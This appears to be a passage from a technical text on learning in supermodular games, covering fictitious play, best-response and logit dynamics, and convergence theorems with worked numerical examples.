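Query counts don't rule out a polynomial-time algorithm that reads the program for the best responses and exploits its structure. *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail* (Batziou, Hollender and colleagues, November 2026) shows that such an algorithm is unlikely to exist, because any of several standard kinds of cryptographic assumption would rule it out. One pair of assumptions is that repeated squaring has no fast shortcut and that the Fiat–Shamir method, which turns interactive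 proofs into single messages, is secure in a strong sense. If both hold, the time needed for a problem described in M bits grows at least roughly like M raised to a multiple of log M. By the two-player construction, the same limit applies to supermodular games.

For any fixed number of variables, nested halving runs in time polynomial in the length of the game's description, but the difficulty arises as that number grows. The bounds are for the worst case, and the climb can be much faster, as it was in the price game.

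## Best-response dynamics and fictitious play

Simultaneous best responses in a supermodular game can cycle without reaching an equilibrium. In the game of technical standards, for example, they can alternate between (1, 2) and (2, 1). Each player's best response rises with the other's strategy, but this constrains play only when one profile is higher than another, and neither of these two profiles is higher than the other.

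The tool-sharing club can get stuck in the same way. Suppose persons 1 to 4 are members. Person 5 joins because that would make a club of five, which is worth a cost of 4.5. In the same round, person 4 leaves because a club of four is not worth 4.5. In the next round they swap back. The club has four members in every round, although its pure equilibria have three or six.

### What adaptive learning guarantees

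Milgrom and Roberts prove a weaker result that covers a wide class of learning processes, including best-response dynamics and Bayesian learning. Under any of these processes, the strategies that players keep using in a supermodular game eventually lie between the least and greatest equilibria.

The reason is close to the argument for deleting dominated strategies. Opponents never play below their lowest strategies, so a player who learns from experience eventually stops choosing anything below the smallest best response to the lowest profile. Once every player has stopped, older observations fade in importance, and these smallest best responses become the new lower bound on what players expect from one another. Repeating the argument raises the bound through each step of the best-response sequence that starts at the lowest profile. The same reasoning lowers the upper bound through each step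 of the sequence that starts at the highest profile.

In the club, persons 1, 2 and 3 therefore end up as members and persons 7 and 8 do not. The result does not rule out persons 4 and 5 swapping places forever. If the equilibrium is unique, every process in the class converges to it. With the earlier subsidy of 1, for example, the only equilibrium has seven members. If persons 1 to 4 are the initial members, persons 5 and 6 join in the first round and person 7 in the second.

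### Best responding to past frequencies

In fictitious play, each player assumes that the opponent will choose strategies with the same frequencies as in the past, and best responds to those frequencies. George Brown introduced the process around 1950 to calculate the value of zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. If x(t) lists the frequencies with which player 1 has used each strategy after t rounds, then

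x(t + 1) = [t·x(t) + b(t)] / (t + 1),

where b(t) has a 1 for player 1's best response to player 2's record and a 0 for every other strategy.

Responding to the average of past play often ends a mismatch. Suppose two players in the game of technical standards choose (1, 2) in the first round. Each copies the other in the second round, so they mismatch again, and each has now seen the other play both strategies once. Against even frequencies, strategy 2 earns 1 on average and strategy 1 earns 0.5, so both players choose strategy 2 from the third round on.

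Now suppose that matching on either strategy pays each player 1. Player 1 starts out believing that player 2 will choose strategy 2 with probability 0.75, player 2 believes that player 1 will choose strategy 1 with probability 0.75, and each initial belief counts as much as one round of play. They play (2, 1). Player 1's totals for the opponent's strategies 1 and 2 are then 1.25 and 0.75, so player 1 switches to strategy 1, while player 2 switches to strategy 2. After the next round player 1's totals are 1.25 and 1.75, and both players switch back. This repeats, so the players mismatch in every round and earn nothing. Yet their beliefs converge to probability 0.5 on each strategy, which is the mixed equilibrium.

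Researchers usually say that fictitious play converges if beliefs approach the set of Nash equilibria, so this example counts as convergence. Once two players in a coordination game match, they keep matching, because both records then favour that strategy even more. Until then they mismatch every round, so their frequencies of strategy 1 add up to one. Beliefs can therefore approach the mixed equilibrium only if its two probabilities of strategy 1 happen to add up to one as well, but in the game of technical standards they add up to 4/3. Berger (2003) notes in *Some Notes on Learning in Games with Strategic Complementarities* that convergence to a mixed equilibrium is similarly exceptional in a larger class of games with complementarities.

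Berger (2006) points out that in Brown's original version the players update in turn. Player 2 would then see player 1's first choice of strategy 2 before moving and, with totals of 0.75 and 1.25, would match it at once.

Fictitious play always converges in a supermodular game if both players' records initially contain only their lowest strategies and they break ties downwards. Each choice is then at least as high as all the earlier ones, so the players change strategy finitely often and settle at the least equilibrium. Similarly, if they start from their highest strategies and break ties upwards, they settle at the greatest equilibrium. The difficult starting points are those where one player's record is high and the other's is low, or where the records are mixed.

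### The link to the best response dynamic

Each new round changes a long record only slightly, so it is natural to treat the process as continuous. The record then follows ẋ = (b − x)/t, which is the best response dynamic divided by the elapsed time t. Wu, Mu and Yang (2024), in *On the Convergence of Fictitious Play Algorithm in Repeated Games*, compare the two solutions while the best response b stays the same:

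- fictitious play: x(t) = (1 − t₀/t)b + (t₀/t)x₀
- best response dynamic: x(t) = (1 − e^(t₀−t))b + e^(t₀−t)x₀

Here x₀ is the starting point at time t₀. Both processes move in a straight line towards b and turn at the same places, so they trace the same path at different speeds. One unit of time in the best response dynamic corresponds to multiplying the length of the record by e (about 2.72). A player with a record of 20 rounds needs 20 more to move halfway to a new strategy, and a player with a record of 1,000 needs 1,000 more.

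A theorem about the paths of continuous fictitious play also applies to the best response dynamic, and vice versa, with one population for each player and population shares in place of frequencies. The processes can differ at ties, where the best response dynamic allows a population to move towards a mixture, while players in continuous fictitious play must choose a pure strategy.

### A convergence theorem

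Vijay Krishna proved in 1992 that fictitious play converges in supermodular games with diminishing returns, assuming that players always break ties in favour of the highest strategy. Sandholm gives a version for the best response dynamic that replaces the tie-breaking rule with a condition on payoffs. It applies to two-player games that meet three conditions:

- The game is strictly supermodular, so a player's gain from moving up one level is strictly larger when the opponent is on a higher level.
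- Returns are strictly diminishing. Against any fixed strategy of the opponent, each further step up adds less than the one before.
- The game is nondegenerate, meaning that no player is indifferent between two pure strategies against any pure strategy of the opponent.

Under these conditions, every simple solution converges to a pure Nash equilibrium. A solution is simple if each population moves towards one pure strategy at a time and changes its target only finitely many times in any finite period.

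For example, suppose two people on a joint project each choose an effort of 1, 2 or 3. Each earns the product of the two efforts, minus a cost of 0, 1.4 or 3.9 for their own effort.

| | Partner on 1 | Partner on 2 | Partner on 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Effort 1** | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **Effort 2** | 0.6 | 2.6 | 4.6 |
| **Effort 3** | −0.9 | 2.1 | 5.1 |

Each player's best response is always to match the partner's effort, so there are three pure equilibria. From (1, 3), simultaneous best responses alternate between (1, 3) and (3, 1) forever.

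Fictitious play settles at (2, 2) in the following example. Suppose that in the first 20 rounds person 1 always chose 1 and person 2 always chose 3. Payoffs are linear in the partner's effort, so only the partner's average matters. Effort 2 beats effort 1 when that average is above 1.4, and effort 3 beats effort 2 when it is above 2.5. Person 1 therefore switches to 3 and person 2 to 1. Around round 25, person 1's average has risen to 1.4 and person 2 switches to 2. Around round 30, person 2's average has fallen to 2.5 and person 1 also switches to 2, and both choose 2 from then on.

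### The proof

The proof follows the players' current targets, which change from (3, 1) to (3, 2) to (2, 2) in the example.

Suppose player 1 switches from strategy i to strategy i′ while player 2 has been choosing j. Player 1's advantage from i′ over i is an average over player 2's record, so as the record moves in a straight line towards j, the advantage moves steadily towards its value against j. The advantage was at most zero before the switch and is exactly zero at the switch, so its value against j cannot be negative. Nondegeneracy rules out zero, so i′ is strictly better than i against j. After the switch, player 2's record moves towards a strategy j′, which may differ from j, and i′ remains a best response. The same reasoning shows that i′ is also strictly better than i against j′.

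An improvement step is a change of strategy by one player, at a pure profile, that raises that player's payoff. If one player switches targets, the change is an improvement step. If both switch at once, from (i, j) to (i′, j′), the change consists of two improvement steps. Player 1 gains by moving from i to i′ against j, and player 2 then gains by moving from j to j′ against i′.

Diminishing returns hold against every pure strategy of the opponent, so they also hold on average against any record of the opponent's play. A player's payoff therefore rises to a peak and then falls as the player's own strategy rises, and only two neighbouring strategies can tie for best. Since players switch only at ties, each switch moves a player by only one level.

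Finally, complementarity rules out a cycle of one-level improvement steps. Both players must move in any such cycle, since a player moving alone would gain at every step and could never return to the original payoff. So at some point player 2 steps up from j to j + 1 while player 1 is on some level i. By complementarity, this step also raises player 2's payoff whenever player 1 is above i, so player 2 can step back down from j + 1 to j only when player 1 is below i. Before that, player 1 must step down from i to i − 1 while player 2 is above j. By complementarity, that step would also raise player 1's payoff against j and every level below it.

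Consider the profiles in which player 1 is on level i or higher and player 2 is on level j or lower. The cycle has to re-enter this block to return to (i, j). Player 2 cannot enter it by stepping down from j + 1, because that step lowers player 2's payoff when player 1 is on i or higher. Player 1 cannot enter it by stepping up from i − 1, because that step lowers player 1's payoff when player 2 is on j or lower, so the cycle cannot close.

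A finite game has finitely many pure profiles, so if the players kept switching forever, they would have to repeat one and form a cycle. Cycles are impossible here, so the players switch only finitely often. After the last switch they move towards a fixed profile, which remains a best response along the whole path. Because payoffs are continuous, that profile is also a best response to itself.

### What each condition does

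Without complementarity, players can keep switching strategies forever. Matching Pennies meets the other two conditions, yet its players switch endlessly while their beliefs converge to even odds. In larger games, even beliefs can fail to converge. In Lloyd Shapley's 1964 example, each player has three strategies. Player 1 wants to match player 2, and player 2 wants to be one strategy ahead of player 1, with 1 counting as one ahead of 3. Play cycles through six strategy profiles, staying at each for longer and longer, and beliefs approach a cycle around the only equilibrium, where each player plays all three strategies with equal probability.

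Nondegeneracy ensures that every switch is a strict improvement. Without nondegeneracy, strategy 1 might always be best for player 2 while player 1 earns the same from both strategies against it. Player 1 could then switch between them in longer and longer spells and never settle on one state, though every state along the way would be an equilibrium. In 1996, Dov Monderer and Aner Sela found a worse case, a degenerate two-by-two supermodular game in which beliefs need not approach equilibrium.

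With diminishing returns, players change their effort by only one level at a time. If effort 2 in the joint project cost 2.4 instead of 1.4, it would never be the best choice. Each person would switch directly between 1 and 3 when the partner's average effort passed 1.95. The argument about the block would then not apply, because a player could jump into the block from further away.

The proof also requires exactly two players. With three, a player's advantage from switching depends jointly on both opponents' records, so it need not move in one direction as those records change.

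Because the step that rules out cycles uses only the signs of gains, Berger (2004), in *Two More Classes of Games with the Fictitious Play Property*, extends the theorem to what Berger calls quasi-supermodular games, whose payoffs satisfy only the ordinal single-crossing property. This answers a question that Krishna had left open. The proof still requires diminishing returns, which depend on the sizes of gains. Berger's 2003 paper proves the corresponding result for play in separate rounds.

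### Without diminishing returns

Many researchers have suspected that fictitious play converges in every nondegenerate two-player supermodular game, even without diminishing returns. Sunku Hahn confirmed this for three-by-three games in 1999, using Krishna's tie-breaking rule. Berger proved convergence without that rule for continuous fictitious play in all quasi-supermodular games where one player has at most three strategies or both have four.

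These proofs use the fact that every change of targets consists of improvement steps. If a nondegenerate game has no cycles of improvement steps, the players must eventually stop switching. Berger deletes the dominated strategies, which players never choose in fictitious play, and shows that the small games that remain have no such cycles.

The method stops working when one player has four strategies and the other has five, as Berger's example shows.

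| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 3, 4 | 3, 3 | 2, 2 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **2** | 2, 2 | 2, 4 | 3, 1 | 3, 0 | 1, 3 |
| **3** | 1, 2 | 0, 4 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |
| **4** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 3, 4 |

This game satisfies single crossing and has no dominated pure strategies, but it has a cycle of nine improvement steps.

The cycle starts at (1, 4). Player 2 moves to strategy 3, and player 1 moves to 2. Player 2 then moves to 1 and then to 5, and player 1 moves to 3. Player 2 moves to 2, player 1 to 4, and player 2 to 4. Finally, player 1 returns to 1, which closes the cycle.

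Several of these steps skip levels. In the step from (2, 1) to (2, 5), for example, player 2 moves up four levels and gains 1.

Fictitious play does not follow this cycle, so the cycle does not refute the conjecture. The cycle passes through player 1's strategy 3, which never earns more than the average of strategies 2 and 4. Against player 2's five strategies, strategy 3 earns 1, 0, 0, 0 and 2, while the average is 1, 1.5, 2, 2 and 2. Strategy 3 is therefore a best response only when player 2's record is split exactly evenly between strategies 1 and 5, and a continuous record passes through that point only for an instant. Deleting strategy 3 leaves a game with no improvement cycles, so fictitious play converges. A counterexample would need a cycle among strategies that are each best responses to a whole range of records.

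### Preference graphs

*Preference graphs* (Biggar and Shames, 2025) bases a general account of games on this reasoning. A preference graph has a node for each pure profile and an arrow for each improvement step. The pure equilibria of a nondegenerate game are the nodes with no outgoing arrows, and the game is an ordinal potential game exactly when its graph has no cycles. Single crossing is a condition on the directions of the arrows.

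Biggar and Shames argue that the full graph is a better guide to processes based on best responses than the best-response arrows alone. They cite a nine-by-nine game by Dean Foster and Peyton Young in which best-response arrows form no cycle, yet fictitious play from some starting points follows a cycle of 18 profiles. No step in this cycle leads to a best response to the opponent's current strategy, because the players are responding to the whole record of play.

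Whether beliefs converge also depends on the length of the cycle. In Matching Pennies, the players cycle through four profiles and their beliefs still converge. Biggar and Shames report a 1998 result by Krishna and Tomas Sjöström that if fictitious play robustly follows any longer cycle, beliefs do not converge. Shapley's game has the smallest two-player graph with neither a pure equilibrium nor a four-profile cycle.

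Golden proves that a strictly supermodular two-player game cannot have a cycle of four strategy profiles. If player 1 gains by moving up while player 2 is low, player 1 also gains by moving up while player 2 is high, so the step back down that such a cycle needs would lower player 1's payoff. Any cycle therefore includes at least six profiles. If fictitious play robustly followed a cycle in such a game, beliefs would not converge, and the conjecture that fictitious play converges in these games would be false.

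Golden also gives a three-by-three supermodular game with a cycle of length six. The example does not contradict Berger's theorem, because the cycle uses each player's strategy 2, which always earns less than strategy 1. Deleting strategy 2 removes the cycle.

### Payoffs driven by a single factor

Golden's main theorem is that supermodular games with payoffs of the form f(own strategy) × g(opponent's strategy) have no improvement cycles, however many strategies they have. These are the product payoffs from the discussion of the matrix test, and their payoff matrices have rank one. We can take both f and g to be increasing, since changing the sign of both leaves the payoffs unchanged.

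Suppose two investors each choose a level of 1, 2 or 3, and an investor at level x earns x(y − 1.5) when the other is at level y. The investor always earns more by lowering x when y is 1, because y − 1.5 is then negative, and by raising x when y is 2 or 3, because it is then positive.

This leaves four cases. If both investors want to move up, each increase gives the other more reason to increase, so neither moves down again. If both want to move down, neither moves up again. If one wants to move up and the other down, they continue in those directions until one crosses the other's threshold, which puts them in one of the first two cases. So no profile recurs. From (1, 3), for example, play reaches (3, 3) if investor 1 moves first and (1, 1) if investor 2 does.

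The result still holds if payoffs change slightly. In this example, an investor who switches strategies always gains or loses at least 0.5. Changing every payoff by less than 0.25 therefore cannot reverse any preference, so the new game has no cycles either, even if it is no longer supermodular.

The theorem and Berger's result for ordinal potential games together imply that fictitious play converges in every nondegenerate supermodular game of this kind. Fictitious play also has a shorter convergence proof. A player's best response is always the highest or lowest strategy, depending on whether the average of g is positive or negative, so play soon reduces to a two-by-two coordination game. The theorem is more useful when players make any switch that improves their payoff, since they may stop at intermediate strategies. Adding a cost that depends on a player's own strategy, as in the joint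 project, generally takes a game outside this class.

### Very large populations choosing when to stop

Dianetti, Dumitrescu and colleagues (2025), in *Entropy Regularization in Mean-Field Games of Optimal Stopping*, prove that a version of fictitious play converges when a continuum of players each choose when to stop a random process. In this version, the representative player repeatedly responds to the population's past behaviour.

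Exact best responses are awkward here because a small change in the population can cause a large change in the best time to stop. Dianetti and colleagues therefore let players randomise their stopping times and add a reward for randomness, called an entropy term. This term makes the objective strictly concave, so optimal players stop gradually instead of all at once. Fictitious play converges in this modified game if payoffs are supermodular, or under a monotonicity condition from the mean-field literature. As the weight on the entropy term shrinks to zero, the modified game's equilibria approach equilibria of the original game, at least along a subsequence.

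### What remains unproved

In February 2025, Biggar and Shames knew of no proof that fictitious play converges in all quasi-supermodular games, and of no counterexample. It is known to converge in nondegenerate two-player games of this kind that have diminishing returns, a unique equilibrium or no improvement cycles. It also converges in those where, after dominated strategies are deleted, one player has at most three strategies or both have four. In the remaining games, play must still end up between the least and greatest equilibria, and it converges from the lowest and highest starting points.

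Berger suggests the conjecture may need to be weakened to convergence from almost all starting points. The proofs for small games cover only the continuous process. When play happens in separate rounds, both players can switch at once and overshoot, as the mismatched players with equal payoffs do in every round.

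## Noisy best responses and convergence from almost every starting point

Adding a little randomness to payoffs removes most of the restrictions in the last section. In work published in 2002 and 2007, Josef Hofbauer and William Sandholm proved that noisy best responses in a supermodular game converge from almost every starting state. They converge to an equilibrium of the noisy process, which is close to a Nash equilibrium when the noise is small. The theorem allows any number of populations and strategies and does not require diminishing returns.

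### Why noise smooths the best response

In the game of technical standards, strategy 2 is the best response when more than a third of the population uses it. Agents who revise all pick strategy 1 when the share d on strategy 2 is 33%, and strategy 2 when it is 34%. The best response has no derivative at the jump, so the calculus of smooth dynamical systems does not apply to it.

Now suppose that each time an agent revises, a new random amount is added to the payoff of each strategy, and the agent picks the strategy with the highest total. Hofbauer and Sandholm interpret these amounts as small influences on behaviour or, when they are large, as a taste for variety. At a given state, some agents choose strategy 1 and others strategy 2, and the proportions change smoothly with d.

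The standard case is the logit rule, under which an agent chooses strategy i with probability

exp(Fᵢ/η) / Σⱼ exp(Fⱼ/η).

The noise level is η > 0. With η = 0.1, a revising agent chooses strategy 2 with probability 8% when d is 25% and with probability 88% when d is 40%. The rule approaches the exact best response as η approaches zero, and it approaches a uniformly random choice as η grows. The logit rule arises when the random amounts are independent and follow the extreme value distribution, a skewed bell curve.

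Write C(π) for the list of choice probabilities when the payoffs are π. The perturbed best response dynamic is

ẋ = C(F(x)) − x,

and under the logit rule it is also called the logit dynamic. Its rest points are perturbed equilibria, or logit equilibria under the logit rule. In the game of technical standards with η = 0.1, they have 0.005%, 31% and almost 100% of the population on strategy 2, compared with 0%, 33% and 100% in the Nash equilibria.

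### The dynamic in tail sums

The proof tracks the tail sums v = Σx instead of the shares. The shares can be recovered from them as x = e₁ + Σ̃v, where e₁ is the state with everyone on strategy 1. With three strategies this gives (1 − v₁, v₁ − v₂, v₂). In these variables the dynamic becomes

v̇ = ΣC(F(e₁ + Σ̃v)) − v.

By the chain rule, the matrix of derivatives of the right-hand side is Σ DC DF Σ̃ − I, where DC contains the derivatives of the choice probabilities with respect to payoffs. The aim is to bring the test matrix Σ̃′DFΣ̃ into this expression. Transposing the earlier identity Σ̃Σ = I − Ω gives I = Σ′Σ̃′ + Ω′, which can be inserted between DC and DF. The term with Ω′ disappears, because DC Ω′ measures what happens when all payoffs rise by the same amount, and that never changes anyone's choice. What remains is

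(Σ DC Σ′)(Σ̃′DFΣ̃) − I.

The noise determines the first matrix in this product, and the game determines the second, which is the test matrix.

Every entry of the noise matrix Σ DC Σ′ is positive. Entry (i, j) is the rate at which the probability of choosing a strategy above i rises when the payoffs to all strategies above j rise by the same amount. Such a rise shifts probability from the strategies at or below j to those above j. If i is at least j, every strategy above i gains probability. If i is less than j, every strategy at or below i loses probability, so the probability of choosing above i rises.

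Under the logit rule, entry (i, j) is the probability of choosing a level above the higher of i and j, times the probability of choosing a level at or below the lower one, divided by η.

The test matrix of a supermodular game has no negative entries, so neither does the product of the two matrices. Subtracting I changes only the diagonal, so raising one tail sum never lowers the growth rate of another. A differential equation with this property is called cooperative.

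### Two worked examples

Take the game of technical standards with two populations, where the test matrix is [[0, 3], [3, 0]]. Let 40% of population 1 and 30% of population 2 use strategy 2, and let η = 0.2. Strategy 2's advantage is 3 × 0.3 − 1 = −0.1 for population 1 and 3 × 0.4 − 1 = 0.2 for population 2, so revising agents choose it with probabilities 0.38 and 0.73. By the formula, the entries of the noise matrix are 0.38 × 0.62/0.2 ≈ 1.18 and 0.73 × 0.27/0.2 ≈ 0.98. Multiplying by 3 and subtracting the identity gives

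[[−1, 3.5], [2.9, −1]].

If the share of population 2 on strategy 2 rises by one percentage point, the growth rate of population 1's share rises by about 0.035. Both off-diagonal entries are positive, so the system is cooperative at this state.

The minimum-effort game shows what noise adds. Its test matrix is 2I, whose zeros mean that people who move from level 2 to level 3 do not change the advantage of level 2 over level 1. At the state (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) with η = 0.5, the matrix of derivatives is

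[[−0.02, 0.23], [0.23, −0.55]].

The zeros are now positive. When agents move to level 3, its payoff rises, which attracts some agents who would otherwise have chosen level 1. The share above level 1 therefore also grows faster.

The coordination game with payoffs diag(1, 2, 3) is not cooperative in this sense. At the state (6/11, 3/11, 2/11), where all payoffs are equal, one of the off-diagonal derivatives is −1/(9η). When agents move from strategy 1 to strategy 2, they make strategy 2 more attractive, which draws other agents away from strategy 3.

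### From cooperation to convergence

The mathematician Morris Hirsch developed the theory of cooperative systems in the 1980s. Its main fact is that such systems preserve order, meaning that a solution that starts above another never falls below it. If the two become equal in one variable, that variable grows at least as fast in the upper solution, because every other variable is still at least as high there.

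Order preservation determines what happens from the lowest state, where everyone plays strategy 1. No state is lower, so the population's state a short time later is at least as high. Running both states forward preserves this ranking, so the tail sums never fall. They cannot exceed one, so they converge to a perturbed equilibrium. Every perturbed equilibrium is at least as high as the starting state and therefore stays at least as high as this solution, so the limit is the least perturbed equilibrium. Similarly, the solution from the highest state falls to the greatest perturbed equilibrium. All other solutions stay between these two.

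For solutions in the middle, the proof needs a stronger property. If one state is higher than another in even one variable and lower in none, its solution must be strictly higher in every variable at all later times. The system then has two further features:

- A solution cannot keep returning close to two different states of which one is above the other. In any persistent cycle, some shares must therefore rise while others fall.
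- If one solution starts above another, either its whole long-run path lies above the other's or both converge to the same rest point.

Any small upward push therefore moves a population off a cycle permanently, because its new long-run path must lie above the old one. Hirsch uses this instability to show that the set of starting states from which the population fails to converge has volume zero.

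The theorem applies to any supermodular game with continuously differentiable payoffs in which effects spread widely enough, a condition called irreducibility. The noise must have a density that is positive everywhere and smooth enough to give the choice probabilities continuous derivatives. Then:

1. The solutions from the lowest and highest states converge to the least and greatest perturbed equilibria. The set of states between these two equilibria contains the long-run behaviour of every solution and is globally asymptotically stable.
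2. Solutions from an open, dense set of starting states of full measure converge to perturbed equilibria.

A unique perturbed equilibrium is globally asymptotically stable. The theorem holds at every positive noise level, but not for exact best responses.

### How far effects must spread

If moves from strategy j to strategy j + 1 changed nobody's incentives, a lead at that level would not spread to other levels. The strictest way to prevent this is to require every entry of the test matrix to be positive. Sandholm's 2015 chapter states the theorem for one population under strict supermodularity, which would exclude the minimum-effort game. Sandholm's book requires only that each column of the test matrix contain a positive entry, and the minimum-effort game meets this condition.

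The book proves its version for one population, and there the column condition is enough. With several populations it is too weak for the proof. In the earlier model of workers and firms, suppose that workers learn from skilled colleagues (g < 0) and that better technology raises the return to skill (b > 0), but that firms do not care how skilled the workforce is (d = 0). The test matrix is then

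| | Workers move 1 to 2 | Workers move 2 to 3 | Firms move 1 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Workers: 2 over 1** | −g | −g | b |
| **Workers: 3 over 2** | −g | −g | b |
| **Firms: 2 over 1** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every column has a positive entry. But if two economies differ only in their workers' skill, their firms behave identically forever, so the economy with more skilled workers never gets ahead in every variable. The general proof does not cover this example, but play still settles because the firms settle on a fixed mix of technologies and the workers then adjust to it.

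Hofbauer and Sandholm use a condition that does work for several populations. However the one-step moves of all the populations are divided into two groups, some move in each group must strictly raise a one-step advantage in a population that has a move in the other group. In effect, every population must influence every other, directly or through other populations. If d is positive in the model above, workers and firms influence each other, so the condition holds. For a single population with at least three strategies, the condition reduces to the one in the book.

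The condition must also hold at every state. In the earlier joint project, which pays only if all three participants contribute, it fails at states where two populations contain no contributors, because the third population's choices then affect nobody. With noise, some agents always choose to contribute, so each population soon has at least a small share of contributors, and the argument works on the smaller set of states where this is true.

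### Noise and deliberate randomising

Agents might also randomise on purpose. Suppose an agent chooses the probabilities y of playing each strategy and receives the average payoff minus a penalty V(y), which is higher when y is close to a pure strategy. If V(y) = η Σ yᵢ ln yᵢ, the logit rule gives the best y. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2001), in *Evolution and Learning in Games with Randomly Disturbed Payoffs*, prove that every choice rule based on random payoffs can also be derived from some penalty of this kind.

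Not every cost function corresponds to a distribution of noise. With four or more strategies, for example, −Σ ln yᵢ does not. The convergence proof still works for this cost, because a higher payoff to one strategy lowers the chance of choosing each of the others. The proof fails for costs that link strategies together.

For example, suppose there are three strategies, numbered 1 to 3, and the agent pays the logit cost plus 3η times the squared distance of their average strategy from 2. When the payoffs are equal, the agent chooses each strategy with probability 1/3. If the payoff to strategy 3 then rises slightly, the agent chooses strategy 3 more often, but also chooses strategy 1 more often to keep the average near 2. For every 4 percentage points that strategy 3 gains, strategy 1 gains 1 and strategy 2 loses 5.

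Under this rule, the noise matrix has a negative entry, because raising the payoff to level 3 lowers the chance of choosing a level above 1. In the minimum-effort game, people who move from level 2 to level 3 raise only the payoff to level 3. Near a state with equal payoffs, their move therefore makes the share of people above level 1 grow more slowly, so the system is not cooperative. Random payoffs cannot have this effect, because any agent who switches when the payoff to level 3 rises switches to level 3.

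### Five populations in a ring

Sandholm gives an example in which some starting states never lead to equilibrium. Five populations form a ring, and each has two strategies. A member of one population earns 1 for matching a member of the next and 0 otherwise. Influence runs in only one direction, but it goes all the way round the ring, so the theorem applies. If the noise is not too large, there are three perturbed equilibria, one with an even split in every population and two in which nearly everyone uses the same strategy.

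Let e be a population's deviation from an even split and e⁺ the deviation of the next population. Close to the even split,

ė = 2g·e⁺ − e,

where g is the density, at zero, of the difference between the two strategies' noise terms. Under the logit rule, g = 1/(4η). Three patterns of deviation behave differently:

| Pattern of deviations | Growth rate | With η = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All five equal | 2g − 1 | 4 |
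| One wave around the ring | 2g·cos 72° − 1 | 0.55 |
| Two waves around the ring | 2g·cos 144° − 1 | −5.05 |

If all five populations lean the same way, they move towards agreement. Almost every starting state ends in agreement. A surface with one dimension fewer than the whole space separates the starting states that lead to agreement on strategy 1 from those that lead to agreement on strategy 2. A state on this surface reaches neither agreement, so it either approaches the even split or never settles. When the one-wave pattern grows, almost no state on the surface settles.

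The book's account needs two corrections. The one-wave pattern grows only if g is above 1.62, or η below about 0.15 under the logit rule. The book assumes only that g is above 1/2, which is enough to make the even split unstable. Besides the even split itself, a thin set of states on the surface also converges, approaching the even split in the two-wave pattern. The book concludes that all states on the surface other than the even split fail to converge.

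One of the endless paths is easy to calculate when best responses are exact. Each population's share on strategy 2 rises towards 1 while the next population's share is above one half, and falls towards 0 while that share is below one half. The five shares can swing between 31% and 69%, each following the next with a delay of about 0.33 units of time, and a full cycle takes about 1.65 units. No two states on this cycle are ranked, because some shares are always high while others are low. If all five shares rose slightly at once, the populations would leave the cycle and all settle on strategy 2.

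With fewer than five populations, a wave around the ring does not grow at any noise level. With four populations, its growth rate is 2g·cos 90° − 1 = −1.

### Finite populations

The dynamic describes a continuum of agents. In a finite population of N agents who revise at random times, the path is random, and each switch moves the state by a step of size 1/N. Hofbauer and Sandholm show that as N grows, this path gets closer to the dynamic's smooth solution over any fixed span of time. In an irreducible supermodular game, a large population that starts near almost any state will therefore, with probability close to one, reach the neighbourhood of a perturbed equilibrium and stay there for a long time.

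A finite population does not stay there forever, because every strategy always has some chance of being chosen and so the population keeps returning to every state. Over an infinite horizon, we can still predict the proportion of time it spends in each part of the state space. Hofbauer and Sandholm prove that as N grows, this time concentrates near the perturbed equilibria that are Lyapunov stable.

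### Stochastic fictitious play

In fictitious play, beliefs can converge while behaviour does not, as with the two players who mismatch in every round while each comes to expect the other to choose either action with equal probability. Drew Fudenberg and David Kreps introduced stochastic fictitious play in 1993 to deal with this. Each player still responds to the record of past play, but the player's payoffs shift by random amounts in every round. The players' choices are then random, and if the records converge, so do the probabilities of their actions.

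As in ordinary fictitious play, each round moves the record of past play towards the latest action, in smaller steps as the record grows. That action is now, on average, the noisy best response, so the record follows the perturbed best response dynamic with random errors.

The errors make convergence harder to prove. In the earlier example, a point moves clockwise round a circle with a single rest point. Small random errors eventually push a record on this path past the rest point and send it round again, so it moves ever more slowly but never converges. By contrast, a large finite population that follows the same path spends almost all its time near the rest point.

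In 2002, Hofbauer and Sandholm could rule out such behaviour in supermodular games only when the state space had at most two dimensions. Benaïm and Faure (2012) removed this limit in *Stochastic Approximation, Cooperative Dynamics and Supermodular Games*. They prove that in a strictly supermodular game, the records almost surely approach either a single perturbed equilibrium or a continuous curve of perturbed equilibria that rises from one end to the other. None of these equilibria is linearly unstable, so small deviations from them do not grow exponentially. If the choice rule is an analytic function, as the logit rule is, such a curve cannot exist and the records converge to a single equilibrium.

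Their proof uses the geometry of the ring example. In a cooperative, irreducible system, any long-run behaviour other than convergence to such equilibria takes place on surfaces that repel nearby solutions. Every action has positive probability in each round, so the errors push the record in every direction, including off the surface, and the dynamic then carries it further away. Earlier theorems of this kind required smoother surfaces than the theory of cooperative systems provides, so Benaïm and Faure first had to weaken that requirement.

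The argument requires only that the dynamic be cooperative and irreducible, so it also applies to the ring. If five players on the ring use stochastic fictitious play with η = 0.1, their records approach one of the two near-agreements with probability one, even if they start exactly on the surface.

### A continuum of strategies

When strategies fill the interval from 0 to 1, the logit rule gives a probability density proportional to exp(payoff/η). Lahkar and colleagues prove their convergence result by approximating the interval with a fine grid, which has finitely many strategies, so Hofbauer and Sandholm's theorem applies. They show that over any finite period the continuous dynamic stays close to the behaviour of a large finite population on a fine enough grid.

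The result applies to games in which agents meet at random in pairs, and it covers only the logit rule. The proof relies on the explicit logit formula, and there is no known general way to derive noisy choices from random payoffs when there is a continuum of strategies.

Noise can replace a whole range of Nash equilibria with a single logit equilibrium. Suppose that an agent who chooses x between 0 and 1 earns xa − x²/2, where a is the average choice in the population. The best response is to choose a, so any state in which everyone makes the same choice is a Nash equilibrium. Under the logit rule, choices follow a bell curve centred on a with variance η, cut off at 0 and 1. If a is below one half, the cut removes more from the lower side, so the average choice is above a and the population average rises. By symmetry, it falls if a is above one half. The only logit equilibrium therefore has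 an average of one half.

The time this takes depends heavily on the noise. If η = 0.04, an average of 0.3 rises at a rate of about 0.03 per unit of time. If η = 0.0025, the curve is so narrow that the cut hardly affects it, and the rate is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, so in practice the average would stay near 0.3.

### How the noise level changes the equilibria

In the one-population game of technical standards, the share d playing strategy 2 in a logit equilibrium solves η·ln(d/(1 − d)) = 3d − 1, and the solutions change with η.

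| Noise level η | Share on strategy 2 in each logit equilibrium |
|---|---|
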